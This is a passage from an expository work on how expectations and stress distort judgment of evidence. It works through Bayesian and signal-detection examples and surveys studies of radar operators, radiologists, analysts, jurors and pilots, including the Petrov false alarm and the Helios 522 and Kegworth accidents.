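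| Operator | Prior probability of an attacker | Likelihood ratio used | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the climb in full | 0.80 | 1/5 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| Discounts the climb to its square root | 0.80 | 1/√5, about 0.45 | 1.8 | 0.64 |
| Takes the climb for a descent, which is five times likelier from an attacker | 0.80 | 5 | 20 | 0.95 |
| Counts the climb in full but began almost certain | 0.98 | 1/5 | 9.8 | 0.91 |

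An operator who discounts the climb still becomes less sure of an attack, so she looks open-minded to others. If she misreads the climb, she becomes more sure of an attack, even though the evidence should have changed her mind.

The operator who began at 0.98 has made no error, although she ends almost as convinced as the one who misread the display. She loses nothing by ignoring the climb and attending to something more urgent if she would do the same thing at 0.91 as at 0.98, which depends on what she is deciding. A probability of 0.91 may be high enough for sending a radio warning but far too low for firing a missile, since about one such contact in eleven would be an airliner. She also needs a good reason for starting at 0.98, and an order to assume that contacts are hostile is not one. She can't keep ignoring climbs indefinitely, because three independent signs as strong as this one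 would bring her down to 0.28. Three glances at the same rising number should lower her estimate much less, because they are far from independent.

She uses her expectation only once, as the prior, while the two operators in error also use theirs to decide how to interpret the climb. In effect, they multiply the correct odds by an extra factor, about 2.2 for the operator who discounts the climb and 25 for the one who reverses it. Lord, Ross and Lepper made a similar distinction. They thought it defensible to be suspicious of a study that contradicts well-supported beliefs, but they faulted their students for discounting a study because of a belief and then treating the remaining evidence as fresh support for that belief.

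It is easiest to count an expectation twice in this way when a display is unclear. If a flickering screen hides whether a contact is climbing or descending, an operator who expects an attack can reasonably guess that it is descending. But she based that guess on her expectation, so it is not further evidence of an attack.

It can be reasonable to discount altitude readings if they are unreliable, but then all their likelihood ratios should be closer to 1, and the operator should discount a descent as heavily as a climb. An operator who uses the full likelihood ratio for descents but the square root of the ratio for climbs will grow more confident even when the evidence is balanced. If she starts at a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4, then a descent with a ratio of 5 and a climb with a ratio of 1/5 should leave her at 0.8. Instead, her odds become 4 × 5 × √(1/5), or about 9, which is a probability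 of 0.90.

### When an expectation moves the criterion

Bayes' rule describes a belief about one contact, whereas researchers usually have records of many yes-or-no decisions. Signal detection theory lets them work out from those records how well a person tells signals from other things and how much evidence the person requires before saying yes. They need two proportions. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of real signals to which the person says yes, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of non-signals to which the person also says yes. Then

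*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. So *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between signals and non-signals as the person perceives them, and it is 0 for someone who cannot tell them apart. The criterion, *c*, is 0 when the person misses signals at the same rate as she raises false alarms, negative when she says yes more readily than that, and positive when she says yes less readily.

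Suppose an operator recognises 84% of attackers and mistakes 16% of airliners for attackers. Her *d′* is 1 − (−1) = 2 and her *c* is 0. After her commander tells her to expect an attack, she recognises 93% of attackers but mistakes 31% of airliners for attackers. The two *z* values are now 1.5 and −0.5, so *d′* is still 2 but *c* has fallen to −0.5. She can tell the two kinds of aircraft apart as well as before, but she needs less evidence to call one an attacker.

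That may be the right response. If both kinds of mistake cost the same and a proportion *p* of contacts are attackers, the criterion that produces the fewest mistakes is

*c* = ln[(1 − *p*) / *p*] / *d′*

where ln is the natural logarithm. With four attackers in every five contacts and a *d′* of 2, this gives −0.69. The operator would then be right 89% of the time, compared with 84% if she left her criterion at zero. The cost falls on the airliners, because she would call 38% of them attackers. If that mistake is much worse than missing an attacker, she should require more evidence than the formula suggests.

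If an expectation made every contact look a little more hostile than it was, hits and false alarms would rise together, and the two measures would be the same as for someone who saw each contact accurately but had lowered her standard for calling it hostile. A shift in *c* therefore doesn't show that perception is intact, but researchers can still ask whether the shift is larger than the expectation justifies.

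Breast cancer screening offers a real but confounded example. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used mammograms of 758 women from the screening programme at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. Half of the women had received a cancer diagnosis within two years of the scan, compared with about one in a hundred or fewer in ordinary screening. Three radiologists read the images, with two assessing each one separately. If either flagged an image, two of the three discussed whether to recall the woman for more tests. Nobody had told the radiologists how many cancers to expect.

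The hospital's original screeners had recalled 61% of the women with cancer (their sensitivity, or hit rate) and cleared 98% of the healthy ones (their specificity, or one minus the false-alarm rate). The study's radiologists, working without AI, recalled 81% and cleared 67%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was in this set and unconsciously became more willing to flag an image.

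The formulas support part of this explanation. The criterion moved from 0.93 to −0.22, as expected if the radiologists had come to think cancer likely. But *d′* also fell, from about 2.4 to 1.3, and a change of criterion alone would not affect it. The study's radiologists were not those who had done the original screening. They also had no earlier images, biopsy history or notes on symptoms, which could make cancers harder to tell from healthy tissue. Their decisions could not send a healthy woman for needless tests, so a false alarm had little consequence. Some of the fall in *d′* may also be an artefact, since the formula assumes that the bell curves for healthy and cancerous images have the same width. Expectation probably contributed to the change, but measuring how much would require giving the same radiologists the same information about sets with different proportions of cancer.

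A criterion that suits one set of images can be badly wrong for another, whatever caused it to shift. Suppose 100 women in 10,000 have cancer. At the original screeners' rates, a hospital would recall 61 of the women with cancer and about 160 healthy women. At the study radiologists' rates, it would recall 81 with cancer and about 3,200 healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect the opposite problem if hospitals use AI to sort mammograms by risk, because a radiologist who knows that a batch is low-risk may require more evidence and miss cancers in it.

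### Does the order of the evidence matter?

Researchers can test whether people count an expectation twice, even when nobody knows the right answer, by changing the order in which reports arrive. Two people who start with the same belief and receive the same independent reports should finish with the same belief, whichever report came first. This is because each report multiplies the odds of the belief, and multiplication gives the same result in any order.

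Suppose someone starts with a 0.5 probability of an attack and gets two reports, one for an attack and one against, each with a likelihood ratio of five in its own direction. She should end at 0.5 again. If she counts the first report in full but reduces the second's likelihood ratio to its square root because it contradicts what she now believes, she ends at 0.69 when the report of an attack comes first and 0.31 when it comes second. Psychologists call this advantage for early evidence *primacy*.

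Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's influential 1992 model predicts the reverse in many tasks of this kind, because contrary evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. A supporting report of strength 0.4 closes 40% of the gap between the current belief and certainty, and a contrary report of the same strength takes away 40% of the current belief. If the supporting report comes first, a belief that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.70 and then falls to 0.42. If the contrary report comes first, it falls to 0.30 and then rises to 0.58. The later report has the greater effect in both orders, a pattern called *recency*.

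In *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, Adelman and Bresnick (1995) put officers of the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system in simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas, and gave them the same information about aircraft in different orders. Under certain conditions, the order changed both how the officers identified an aircraft and what they did about it. *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* describes research at the same facility with officers working alone and in pairs. Adelman reports that these officers also reinterpreted the same information when it came in a different order. They gave more weight to the early information if they could explain the latest item away, and to the latest item if they could not.

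An officer who has already decided that an aircraft is friendly may, for example, blame bad weather when it leaves a safe corridor. This kind of reasoning makes it hard to say whether an order effect is an error. The experiments show that trained officers can reach different decisions from the same items shown in a different order, but this isn't always a mistake, because the order can itself be evidence. An aircraft that strays and then returns to its corridor has behaved differently from one that flies correctly and then leaves.

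*Expert decision-making in evolving situations* (Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner, 1989) tested pairs of Army intelligence analysts on a longer sequence of evidence. The analysts read a battlefield scenario, chose which of three routes an enemy would most likely attack along and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then got three batches of 15 reports and revised their estimate after each batch. Every batch had three reports favouring each of the two most likely routes and nine neutral ones, so confidence in the first choice should have stayed about level on average. Instead it was generally high and tended to rise, whichever route a pair had chosen.

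At the end, the analysts rated all 45 reports on a scale from −2 (contradicts the chosen route) to +2 (supports it). They usually recognised contrary reports as contrary but gave them less weight than supporting ones. They rated some contrary reports as neutral and attributed others to deliberate deception. Armies do try to deceive each other, so an analyst who had considered deception beforehand could reasonably discount reports that might be part of it. An analyst who considered it only when a report proved inconvenient was using the expectation twice, first to reach the conclusion and then to dismiss evidence against it. Because the ratings came last, they may reflect how the analysts justified their conclusion better than how they reached it.

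Legal researchers have tried to measure the shift as it happens. Simon, Pham and colleagues describe work in which people rated 12 inferences that bore on a decision. As the participants moved towards a choice, they came to rate the inferences in its favour as stronger and the others as weaker. Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo asked mock jurors to rate each new piece of evidence and to say which side was ahead. According to a press notice on Newswise, 75% of students and 85% of 148 prospective jurors in Wisconsin distorted the evidence at least somewhat towards the side they thought was leading. Random variation alone would make about half of any group appear to do this, so the percentages are less alarming than they sound. The distortion also grew with the jurors' confidence, which is more telling than the percentages.

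But Carlson and Russo measured only how far a juror's rating lay from an unbiased average. A juror who thought evidence for the defence helped the plaintiff would show distortion, and so would one who merely thought it weak. Cheikes and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two. They gave 24 employees of a research company 60 pieces of evidence about the 1989 gun turret explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The three possible causes were that a crewman had rammed the powder bags too hard, that friction had made a spark, or that a sailor had planted a device. Participants divided 100 points among the causes after every 15 items, and they rated how strongly each item supported or contradicted each cause on the same scale from −2 to +2.

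In 984 ratings of evidence that the researchers thought clearly pointed one way, participants took it to point the other way only 14 times. More often, they gave stronger ratings to evidence for the causes they already favoured. Confidence in a cause after one batch of evidence had a correlation of 0.31 with the ratings of evidence about it in the next batch, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was weaker among the 12 participants who had worked as intelligence analysts (0.23) than among the others (0.47), so experience may help, though the groups were small.

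Even this correlation may not be entirely due to bias. Someone who finds engineering tests more persuasive than testimony about a sailor's state of mind will favour a mechanical cause early on and will also rate later engineering tests highly. Her early confidence and her later ratings both come from her view of what good evidence is, so the first did not cause the second. The rise in confidence that Tolcott found with balanced reports is harder to explain this way, so the two experiments together give reasonable support to the idea that people give too little weight to evidence against their beliefs.

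These results are much weaker evidence that people see the opposite of what is in front of them, which is the error investigators attributed to the coordinator on the Vincennes. Cheikes and colleagues' participants read paragraphs by email, and crews in combat may well mistake evidence for its opposite more often than 14 times in 984. But that claim needs evidence from conditions more like combat.

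### Stanislav Petrov and the false missile warning

Expectations can also protect people from a faulty machine. On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, watching the output of the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

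Petrov read his display correctly and decided it was wrong. He told David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* in 1999 that he had not expected anyone to start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed a launch.

Bayes' rule shows why such reasoning can be sound even when a warning system rarely fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds of an attack in any given hour are 1 to 100,000 and that the system raises a false alarm once in 10,000 hours. Even if it never misses an attack, the odds of an attack after an alarm are only 1 to 10. If only one attack in 20 would begin with as few as five missiles, while a fault could easily show five, the odds drop to about 1 to 200. Petrov's belief about how an attack would begin enters this calculation only once. He held it before the alarm, and it would have led him to take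 a report of hundreds of missiles far more seriously.

He was much less certain than you would expect from these figures. In 2013 he told the BBC that he thought the odds had been about 50-50. People remember his judgment because it turned out to be right, but at even odds it could easily have been wrong. His expectation was too weak to decide what he reported, so that depended on his criterion. A false report of an attack might have started a nuclear war, so he had reason to require better than even odds before reporting one. Another officer with the same doubts about the satellites could have set a lower criterion and passed the warning on.

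## What stress does to the reading of evidence

Petrov read his display correctly under pressure, but the Vincennes investigators thought stress had helped lead one crew member to report the opposite of what his display showed. "Stress" covers threat, time pressure, workload and fatigue, which often occur together in an emergency but may affect judgment in different ways. The inquiry's explanation works only if stress pushes people towards what they already believe, rather than just making them wrong more often.

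### How laboratories produce stress

Threat is the prospect of harm, including harm to one's reputation. It can build for hours, as it did on the Vincennes, or arrive in an instant, as when an alarm startles a pilot. Researchers create it in the laboratory by warning people of electric shocks, having them hold a hand in ice water or making them speak in front of judges. In *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat*, Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues (2018) told 19 volunteers that they would have to give a filmed speech on a surprise topic to a panel, and showed them the room where the panel would sit. These volunteers also had 30 seconds to attempt six difficult maths problems. Another 16 volunteers got easy problems and expected only to write an essay that nobody would judge.

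Nobody had to give the speech, but the threatened group's reported anxiety and skin conductance, a measure of sweating, rose more than the other group's. The difference in cortisol, a stress hormone, was not statistically significant.

A deadline creates time pressure only if people feel they must cope with too little time. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2020) takes this distinction from earlier research. Three minutes may be plenty for an easy question but far too little for a hard one. Researchers therefore set a countdown or keep reminding people of the time, and many then ask how rushed they felt.

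Workload is how much a person has to do at once. Researchers raise it by adding a second task, such as remembering a list of digits, or by giving people more cases, which also leaves less time for each one. Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts*, cite a study of laboratory staff who screened slides for abnormal cells with the help of an automated system. When their time per slide fell from 5 minutes to 3.7, the share of slides they found abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%, and their false-negative rate rose from 3.8% to 7.0%.

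Fatigue comes from long hours of work or lost sleep, and researchers often study it by keeping people awake. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Julian Lim and David Dinges combined the results of many studies of people who had gone up to two days without sleep. Sleep loss greatly increased lapses in simple attention, but its effect on the accuracy of reasoning was small and not statistically significant. A tired operator is therefore likely to miss a value altogether, whether or not it fits what she expects.

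### Four explanations of how stress affects judgment

In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that emotional arousal reduces the number of cues a person uses. Moderate arousal can help, because people ignore irrelevant cues, but as arousal rises further they also miss cues they need. An operator might watch an aircraft's range closely and stop checking its altitude. The altitude readings she misses could have supported or contradicted what she expected. Narrowed attention biases her towards her expectation only if the expectation determines what she keeps watching, or if she fills in the missing information with assumptions.

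People under stress may also decide before they have looked at all the options. Giora Keinan tested this in 1987 with 101 students, who solved problems on a computer with no time limit. He threatened some of them with electric shocks. The threatened students more often answered before they had considered every option, and they looked through the options less systematically. They had no reason to favour a particular answer beforehand, so the experiment is evidence of hasty search but provides little evidence about confirmation bias. But an overseer who expects a particular answer will probably check that one first. If a track seems to fit an F-14 and she stops there, she won't check how well it fits an airliner.

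Stress also reduces working memory, the capacity to hold a small amount of information in mind while using it. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Grant Shields and colleagues found an average loss of about 0.2 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. On consoles like the Vincennes's, an operator who forgets an aircraft's last altitude can't tell whether it is climbing. She could then err in either direction, but if she guesses the missing altitude from what she expects the aircraft to be doing, she is more likely to err toward that expectation.

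Shields and colleagues found a slightly larger loss of about 0.3 standard deviations in cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between tasks or rules. This ability seems more relevant to fixation error, though switching rules in a laboratory task is very different from abandoning one's own view of an emergency.

Stress may shift people from deliberate choices to habits. In a 2009 experiment by Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf, volunteers learned which choices would bring them chocolate milk or orange juice, then ate one of the two flavours until they were full. Unstressed volunteers then made fewer of the choices that led to that flavour. Those who had first held a hand in ice water while someone watched kept making those choices as often as before. The effect may not be general, since Tom Smeets and colleagues reported in 2019 that it depended on how strongly a person's cortisol responded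 to the stress.

A habit can produce the wrong action even when someone has read the evidence correctly. It also favours what the person has practised, which may differ from what she expects at that moment. On the Vincennes, practice and expectation coincided because US crews had mostly been challenging military aircraft. If the ship had spent the month guiding civilian traffic, habit might have protected Flight 655.

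All four explanations predict more errors. They predict errors that favour the expected answer only if we also assume, for example, that people check that answer first or use it to fill gaps in the evidence. These assumptions are plausible, but experiments have to test them separately.

### Why haste can look like bias

People in a hurry also accept weaker evidence. In the diffusion decision model, which psychologists use to analyse quick choices between two options, a person adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches the threshold for one option. Time pressure brings the two thresholds closer together, while an expectation moves the total's starting point towards one of them.

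Suppose an operator starts with odds of *r* to 1 in favour of an attack, and decides as soon as the odds reach *k* to 1 in either direction. If evidence arrives in small steps and she counts all of it correctly, the chance that she calls an airliner an attacker is

(*r* − 1/*k*) / (*k* − 1/*k*)

Replacing *r* with 1/*r* gives the chance that she calls an attacker an airliner. The table compares a careful operator, who waits for odds of 19 to 1, with a hurried one, who settles for 4 to 1.

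| Odds she requires | Odds of an attack at the start | Airliners called attackers | Attackers called airliners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 to 1 | Even | 5% | 5% |
| 19 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 4 to 1 | Even | 20% | 20% |
| 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 47% | 7% |

The same mild expectation adds 5 percentage points to the careful operator's error rate on airliners and 27 to the hurried operator's, though neither has distorted any evidence. If two in three contacts are attackers, the hurried operator is right 80% of the time overall, as her threshold implies. She has less evidence, so she should rely more on what she already knows.

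Hurried people take in less evidence, so they will make more errors in the direction of their expectations even if they have no confirmation bias. This makes experiments on stress harder to interpret. To show that time pressure increases the bias, researchers would need to find that expectations influence people more than the shortage of evidence can explain.

Trueblood and colleagues tested the effects of haste and expectation separately. They asked 37 students and 19 pathologists to say whether images of white blood cells showed "blast" cells, which are associated with acute leukaemia. In some blocks, participants had five seconds to answer and were told to be accurate. In others, they had one second and saw the message "Too Slow!" if they answered late. In a third kind of block, a red dot appeared before half of the images to signal that the next cell was probably a blast. Participants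 knew that the dot was right 65% of the time.

The one-second limit reduced the students' sensitivity (*d′*) from 1.45 to 1.22. Sensitivity fell by a similar amount among the more experienced pathologists, from 2.73 to 2.50, but this drop was not statistically significant. The limit did not reliably change anyone's criterion. When Trueblood and colleagues fitted the diffusion model, which also uses response times, they found that both students and pathologists lowered their thresholds under time pressure. The dot moved both groups' starting points slightly towards "blast".

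These are the two changes in the worked example, and both experts and novices made them. But the experiment never combined the dot with the one-second limit, so it can't show whether people in a hurry rely on an expectation more than they should.

### Deadlines and prior beliefs

Karl Ask and Pär Anders Granhag came closer to testing that combination with 49 criminal investigators. The investigators read the early findings of a murder case and rated how likely the prime suspect was to be guilty. They then read a witness statement that either supported or contradicted the case against the suspect, and repeated their ratings. Investigators with plenty of time adjusted their view to fit the statement, while those under time pressure kept their original view whichever statement they had read.

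The hurried investigators disregarded both the witness who supported their first belief and the one who contradicted it, as if each statement were nearly uninformative, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Psychologists often cite this as evidence that time pressure increases confirmation bias, but an investigator with confirmation bias should welcome the supporting witness and resist the other. Disregarding both preserves a first belief without strengthening it, and could happen simply because people skim whatever they read last. It would still be dangerous in an emergency, where the latest report may show that the first impression was wrong.

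The investigators' judgments of the witness are better evidence of bias. Ask (2006) reports in his doctoral thesis that they considered the statement less reliable when it contradicted the case, although the witness's background and view of events were the same. Investigators with a strong need for quick, definite answers were also less willing to change their minds about the case.

The type of emotion may matter too. In another of Ask's experiments, 61 police officers recalled an event at work that had made them angry or sad, then read about an assault in which a witness either supported or contradicted the case against the suspect. Sad officers rated the suspect's probable guilt about two points lower, on a nine-point scale, when the witness contradicted the case than when the witness supported it. Among angry officers, the gap was half a point. Anger may make people less responsive to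 evidence, but the experiment had no calm group for comparison, so sadness may instead have made officers more responsive.

Ivan Hernandez and Jesse Preston found that mock jurors who had read an unflattering profile of a defendant were less influenced by it if the case summary was hard to read, perhaps because they had to read more carefully. Under time pressure this benefit disappeared. Rosbach and colleagues, discussing time pressure in AI-assisted pathology, cite the study as having shown that a timer increased confirmation bias in legal judgments. But the timer stopped the hard-to-read summary from reducing the bias, which doesn't mean it made the bias worse than it would have been with a legible summary.

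#### Software testers

Studies of software testers provide some of the best evidence on this question, because researchers have repeated the experiment. In the original study, at the University of Oulu in Finland, master's students designed tests for a music app from a written specification. The tests could check behaviour the specification described or situations it left out, such as a user changing location while the app planned a trip. Half the students had 30 minutes and several reminders of the time, while the others had an hour.

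Both groups mostly tested what the specification described, and time pressure made no significant difference. The researchers compared the proportions of described and undescribed behaviour that each student tested, and on this measure the hurried students were if anything slightly less one-sided. They reported feeling much more rushed, so the null result was not due to students failing to notice the deadline. But there were only 21 students in each group, too few to rule out a modest effect.

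Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023) pooled this study with three repetitions in *Confirmation bias and time pressure* and found that time pressure did significantly increase confirmatory testing. They could not identify why results differed between sites. Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues interviewed testers for *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?* and also identified time pressure as a cause.

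The pooled result should count for more than the original null result. Still, a tester with half an hour may sensibly cover the stated requirements before looking for unusual cases. Her tests would then look more confirmatory even if she knew that the software might fail elsewhere. The experiments measured which tests people wrote, so they can't show whether testers were prioritizing sensibly or failing to imagine that they might be wrong.

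#### Doctors and medical students

Van der Vegt and colleagues asked 109 people, mostly final-year medical students, 16 clinical questions. The participants answered first from their own knowledge, then with a search engine for medical papers and a limit of three, six or nine minutes. When they later reported having had more than enough time, searching raised the proportion of correct answers from 36% to 65%. When they reported having had too little, the proportion rose only from 31% to 41%.

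Van der Vegt and colleagues assigned the time limits at random, but the gap between 41% and 65% is based on how rushed people said they had felt, so it is not purely an effect of the deadline. A difficult question is likely to make someone feel rushed and answer wrongly, even if the time limit has no effect on accuracy.

People who felt rushed were less likely to correct a wrong answer, but more likely to abandon a right one. This doesn't fit confirmation bias, which would predict that they cling to their first answers, right or wrong. Since most people had been close to guessing at the start, they may have had few firm beliefs to defend. A hurried search seems to have left them with poor evidence, which sometimes led them to change a correct answer.

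In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, Monick and Zhang (2025) tried to test expectation and time pressure together. They gave 39 emergency physicians a written case that suggested a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. One version put the typical signs at the start in familiar medical terms, such as "hemoptysis". The other scattered the same facts through the text in less suggestive words, such as "blood-tinged sputum". All the physicians listed the three diagnoses they thought most likely, some of them under a 62-second countdown.

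The wording significantly affected whether physicians listed an embolism (*P* = 0.01), but the countdown had no significant effect (*P* = 0.09). Among the 32 who listed it, those with the countdown were more likely to put it first, but the data are compatible with anything from a 1.4-fold to a 121-fold increase in the odds. Monick and Zhang also wanted to test whether the countdown strengthened the effect of the wording, but they had too few physicians. Because the wording steered physicians towards the diagnosis the case was meant to suggest, the experiment can't show whether haste makes them more vulnerable to a misleading expectation.

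Other experiments cast doubt on the idea that quick judgments are especially prone to error. Monick and Zhang cite two in which doctors were about as accurate when told to be quick as when told to be thorough, though another experiment found that time pressure harmed diagnosis. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) gave 117 hospital residents eight cases to diagnose. The residents had already assessed other cases with similar symptoms, which the researchers hoped would tempt them to repeat the earlier diagnosis. But they gave that diagnosis no more often than colleagues who had not seen the earlier case.

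Staal and colleagues found that residents spent an average of 115 seconds on cases they got right and 129 on those they got wrong. If haste were the main cause of their errors, the wrong answers should have been quicker. But the residents had no deadline, and easy cases are both quicker and more often right, so this result doesn't mean that hurrying a doctor is harmless. The researchers also tried to create a bias and failed, so their experiment can't show how time pressure would affect one.

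Findings from other kinds of work are equally mixed. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) reports that time pressure causes more errors in complex tasks than in simple ones and affects experienced workers less, but it also notes conflicting results. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019) describes an experiment in which people under high time pressure were less willing to continue a troubled software project, the opposite of what we would expect if stress simply made people fixate.

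### Threat and the uptake of bad news

Threat can also make people more responsive to unwelcome evidence. Garrett and colleagues asked volunteers to estimate their own chances of experiencing 40 unpleasant events, such as burglary or card fraud. After each estimate, the volunteers saw how common the event was among people like them, and later they estimated their chances again. A figure of 30% was bad news for someone who had guessed 20% and good news for someone who had guessed 40%.

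For each volunteer, the researchers measured how closely changes in the estimates followed the size of the original errors. Among volunteers who expected only to write an essay, the changes followed the errors more closely when the news was good than when it was bad. Among those who expected to give a speech, this difference disappeared because they used bad news better than the essay group did, and good news about as well. The speech had nothing to do with burglary or fraud, so the threat seems to have affected how people used unrelated information.

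Garrett and colleagues found a similar pattern among 28 firefighters in Colorado, who did the task on duty between calls. The more anxious firefighters made more use of bad news. This brings the research closer to dangerous work, but the researchers didn't vary the firefighters' anxiety, so people who are generally more anxious may treat bad news differently.

Some researchers have argued that the usual preference for good news is an artefact of the method used to measure it, but Garrett and Sharot (2017) defended the finding with three further tests in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*. Stress also does not always make beliefs more balanced. In *Self-beneficial belief updating as a coping mechanism for stress-induced negative affect*, people who had gone through a socially stressful evaluation formed increasingly favourable beliefs about their own abilities, compared with people under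 physical stress or no stress.

*Does disconfirmatory evidence shape safety- and danger-related beliefs of trauma-exposed individuals?* describes another experiment with firefighters, by Sopp and colleagues. The firefighters learned that some pictured doors led to gains and others to losses, and then the outcomes switched. Those who had just seen traumatic images were slower to revise their beliefs, particularly about doors that had led to losses.

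For someone watching a radar screen, a sign of attack is bad news and a sign that an aircraft is harmless is good news. If Garrett and colleagues' result applies to radar crews, a frightened crew may be quicker to accept a report that an aircraft is diving towards them. If the firefighters' difficulty with the doors also does, the crew may be slow to accept that a supposed enemy is an airliner. Threat would then strengthen an expectation of attack but weaken an expectation of safety, rather than making people more likely to confirm whatever they already believe. Neither experiment tested this with instrument readings.

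### From a countdown to combat

Experiments with an on-screen countdown can test how judgment changes when people have less time to gather evidence, which is relevant to the Vincennes, where the captain had under four minutes. They can't test the effect of fearing death. Monick and Zhang's physicians took part online at a time they chose, and if the countdown ran out, the survey moved on to the next page. Experiments that ask volunteers to give a speech have the same limit, because even volunteers who dread it know they aren't in physical danger.

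Combat also combines threat, time pressure, workload and often fatigue. These stressors may interact, and experiments that vary one at a time can't show how. Fear in combat might narrow attention far more than any laboratory countdown, but crews train until much of the work is routine, while most volunteers are new to the task. Laboratory results could therefore either overstate or understate the effect on a trained crew.

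In 2012 Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues had 36 police officers respond to videos of suspects who either drew a gun or surrendered. In one condition, a device could fire small plastic bullets at the officers. When it was on, the officers were more inclined to shoot and more often shot suspects who were surrendering. The researchers thought that anxious officers were acting more on what they expected and less on what they saw. That may be right, but if officers needed less evidence to shoot because hesitating could now hurt, they would make the same mistakes with no change in what they saw.

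In a more extreme US Army experiment, reported in 1962, Mitchell Berkun and colleagues put soldiers on a plane and led them to believe that it was about to make an emergency landing. The soldiers then had to fill in complicated forms and answer questions about emergency instructions, and they made more mistakes than soldiers who had not faced the false emergency. The experiment gives good reason to think that fear for one's life makes people less accurate. But the soldiers had no prior belief about the right answers, so their mistakes can't show whether fear makes people see what they expect.

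## Pilots who overlook, misread or misremember their instruments

Unlike the soldiers on Berkun's plane, airline pilots usually know what an instrument should show at each stage of a flight. Flight recorders store much of what it did show, so investigators can compare the two. A pilot who gets a reading wrong may not have looked at the instrument, may have looked without taking in what it showed, or may have taken in something it did not show. Accident investigators can seldom tell these failures apart, because the recorders don't store where anyone was looking. Researchers can distinguish them better by tracking pilots' eyes in a simulator, but those pilots are not in danger.

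### One horn for two warnings

Helios Airways Flight 522 left Larnaca in Cyprus on 14 August 2005, bound for Athens and Prague. The cabin pressure switch was set to manual instead of automatic, probably because an engineer had not reset it after a leak test that morning, though he later said he had. The pilots missed the wrong setting in three sets of checks before and after take-off, despite a green light marked "MANUAL". As the Boeing 737 climbed, the air in the cabin grew thinner.

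Five and a half minutes into Flight 522, at about 12,000 feet, a horn sounded because the cabin pressure was too low. On the 737, the same intermittent horn also warned crews on the ground that they had not set up the aircraft properly for take-off (EASA, 2009). Pilots should respond to a take-off warning by pulling back the throttles and stopping, but to a pressure warning by putting on oxygen masks and stopping the climb. The crew briefly disconnected the autopilot, then disconnected the automatic throttle and pulled the throttles back. Nine seconds later they reconnected the automatic throttle, and the aircraft went on climbing. According to the airline's dispatcher, the captain then radioed to report a take-off configuration warning.

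His last transmission ended nearly eight minutes after the horn began, and both pilots lost consciousness some time later. The aircraft flew on autopilot until the fuel ran out, and all 121 people on board died.

The official Greek inquiry, the Air Accident Investigation & Aviation Safety Board's *Helios Airways Flight HCY522 Boeing 737-31S at Grammatiko, Hellas* (2006), concluded that the pilots had confused the cabin pressure warning with the take-off warning, as other crews had done before them. Most pilots hear this horn only in connection with a take-off, so they would naturally expect it to mean that. They had little reason to expect it at 12,000 feet, where a take-off warning could sound only by mistake. EASA says the crew took it for a false warning, which makes the error easier to understand. They would still have had to think a faulty horn more likely than a real loss of pressure,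 even though they had a dial that showed the cabin altitude.

The evidence for the confusion is indirect. The voice recorder kept only the last 30 minutes of the flight, so the inquiry relied on the throttle movements and what the dispatcher remembered. It considered whether the captain, who was not a native English speaker, had understood the horn and merely called it by the wrong name, but the throttle movements made this less likely.

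About two minutes after the horn started, the crew had contrary evidence when a general caution light came on. Either the air had become too thin to cool the electronic equipment, or the passengers' oxygen masks had dropped. The crew left the light on for 53 seconds, so whichever of these happened second could not trigger it again. The captain began asking an engineer on the ground about the cooling system. The engineer recalled asking him to confirm that the pressure panel was on automatic, and the captain replied by asking where the cooling system's circuit breakers were.

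This looks like a fixation error, but the pilots were by then running short of oxygen, which impairs thinking. When the horn first sounded, the cabin air was only about as thin as the air at 10,000 feet, so lack of oxygen is unlikely to have caused the first mistake, though it may well explain why the pilots failed to correct it. The investigators also blamed poor coordination between the pilots, the airline's management and safety culture, weak regulation, and the manufacturer's ineffective response to earlier pressure incidents. They thought stress from the horn, which nobody silenced, had probably contributed.

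### The wrong engine at Kegworth

On 8 January 1989 a British Midland Boeing 737-400 flying from London to Belfast was climbing through 28,300 feet when part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine. The aircraft shuddered, and the pilots smelled burning. No alarm sounded. The commander asked which engine was causing the trouble, and the first officer answered, "It's the le... it's the right one." Nineteen seconds after the vibration began, the commander told him to throttle it back, and he closed the throttle of the right engine, which was working normally. About two minutes after the vibration began, they shut that engine down. The damaged left engine lost power 2.4 nautical miles from the runway at East Midlands Airport. The aircraft crashed beside a motorway near Kegworth, and 47 passengers died.

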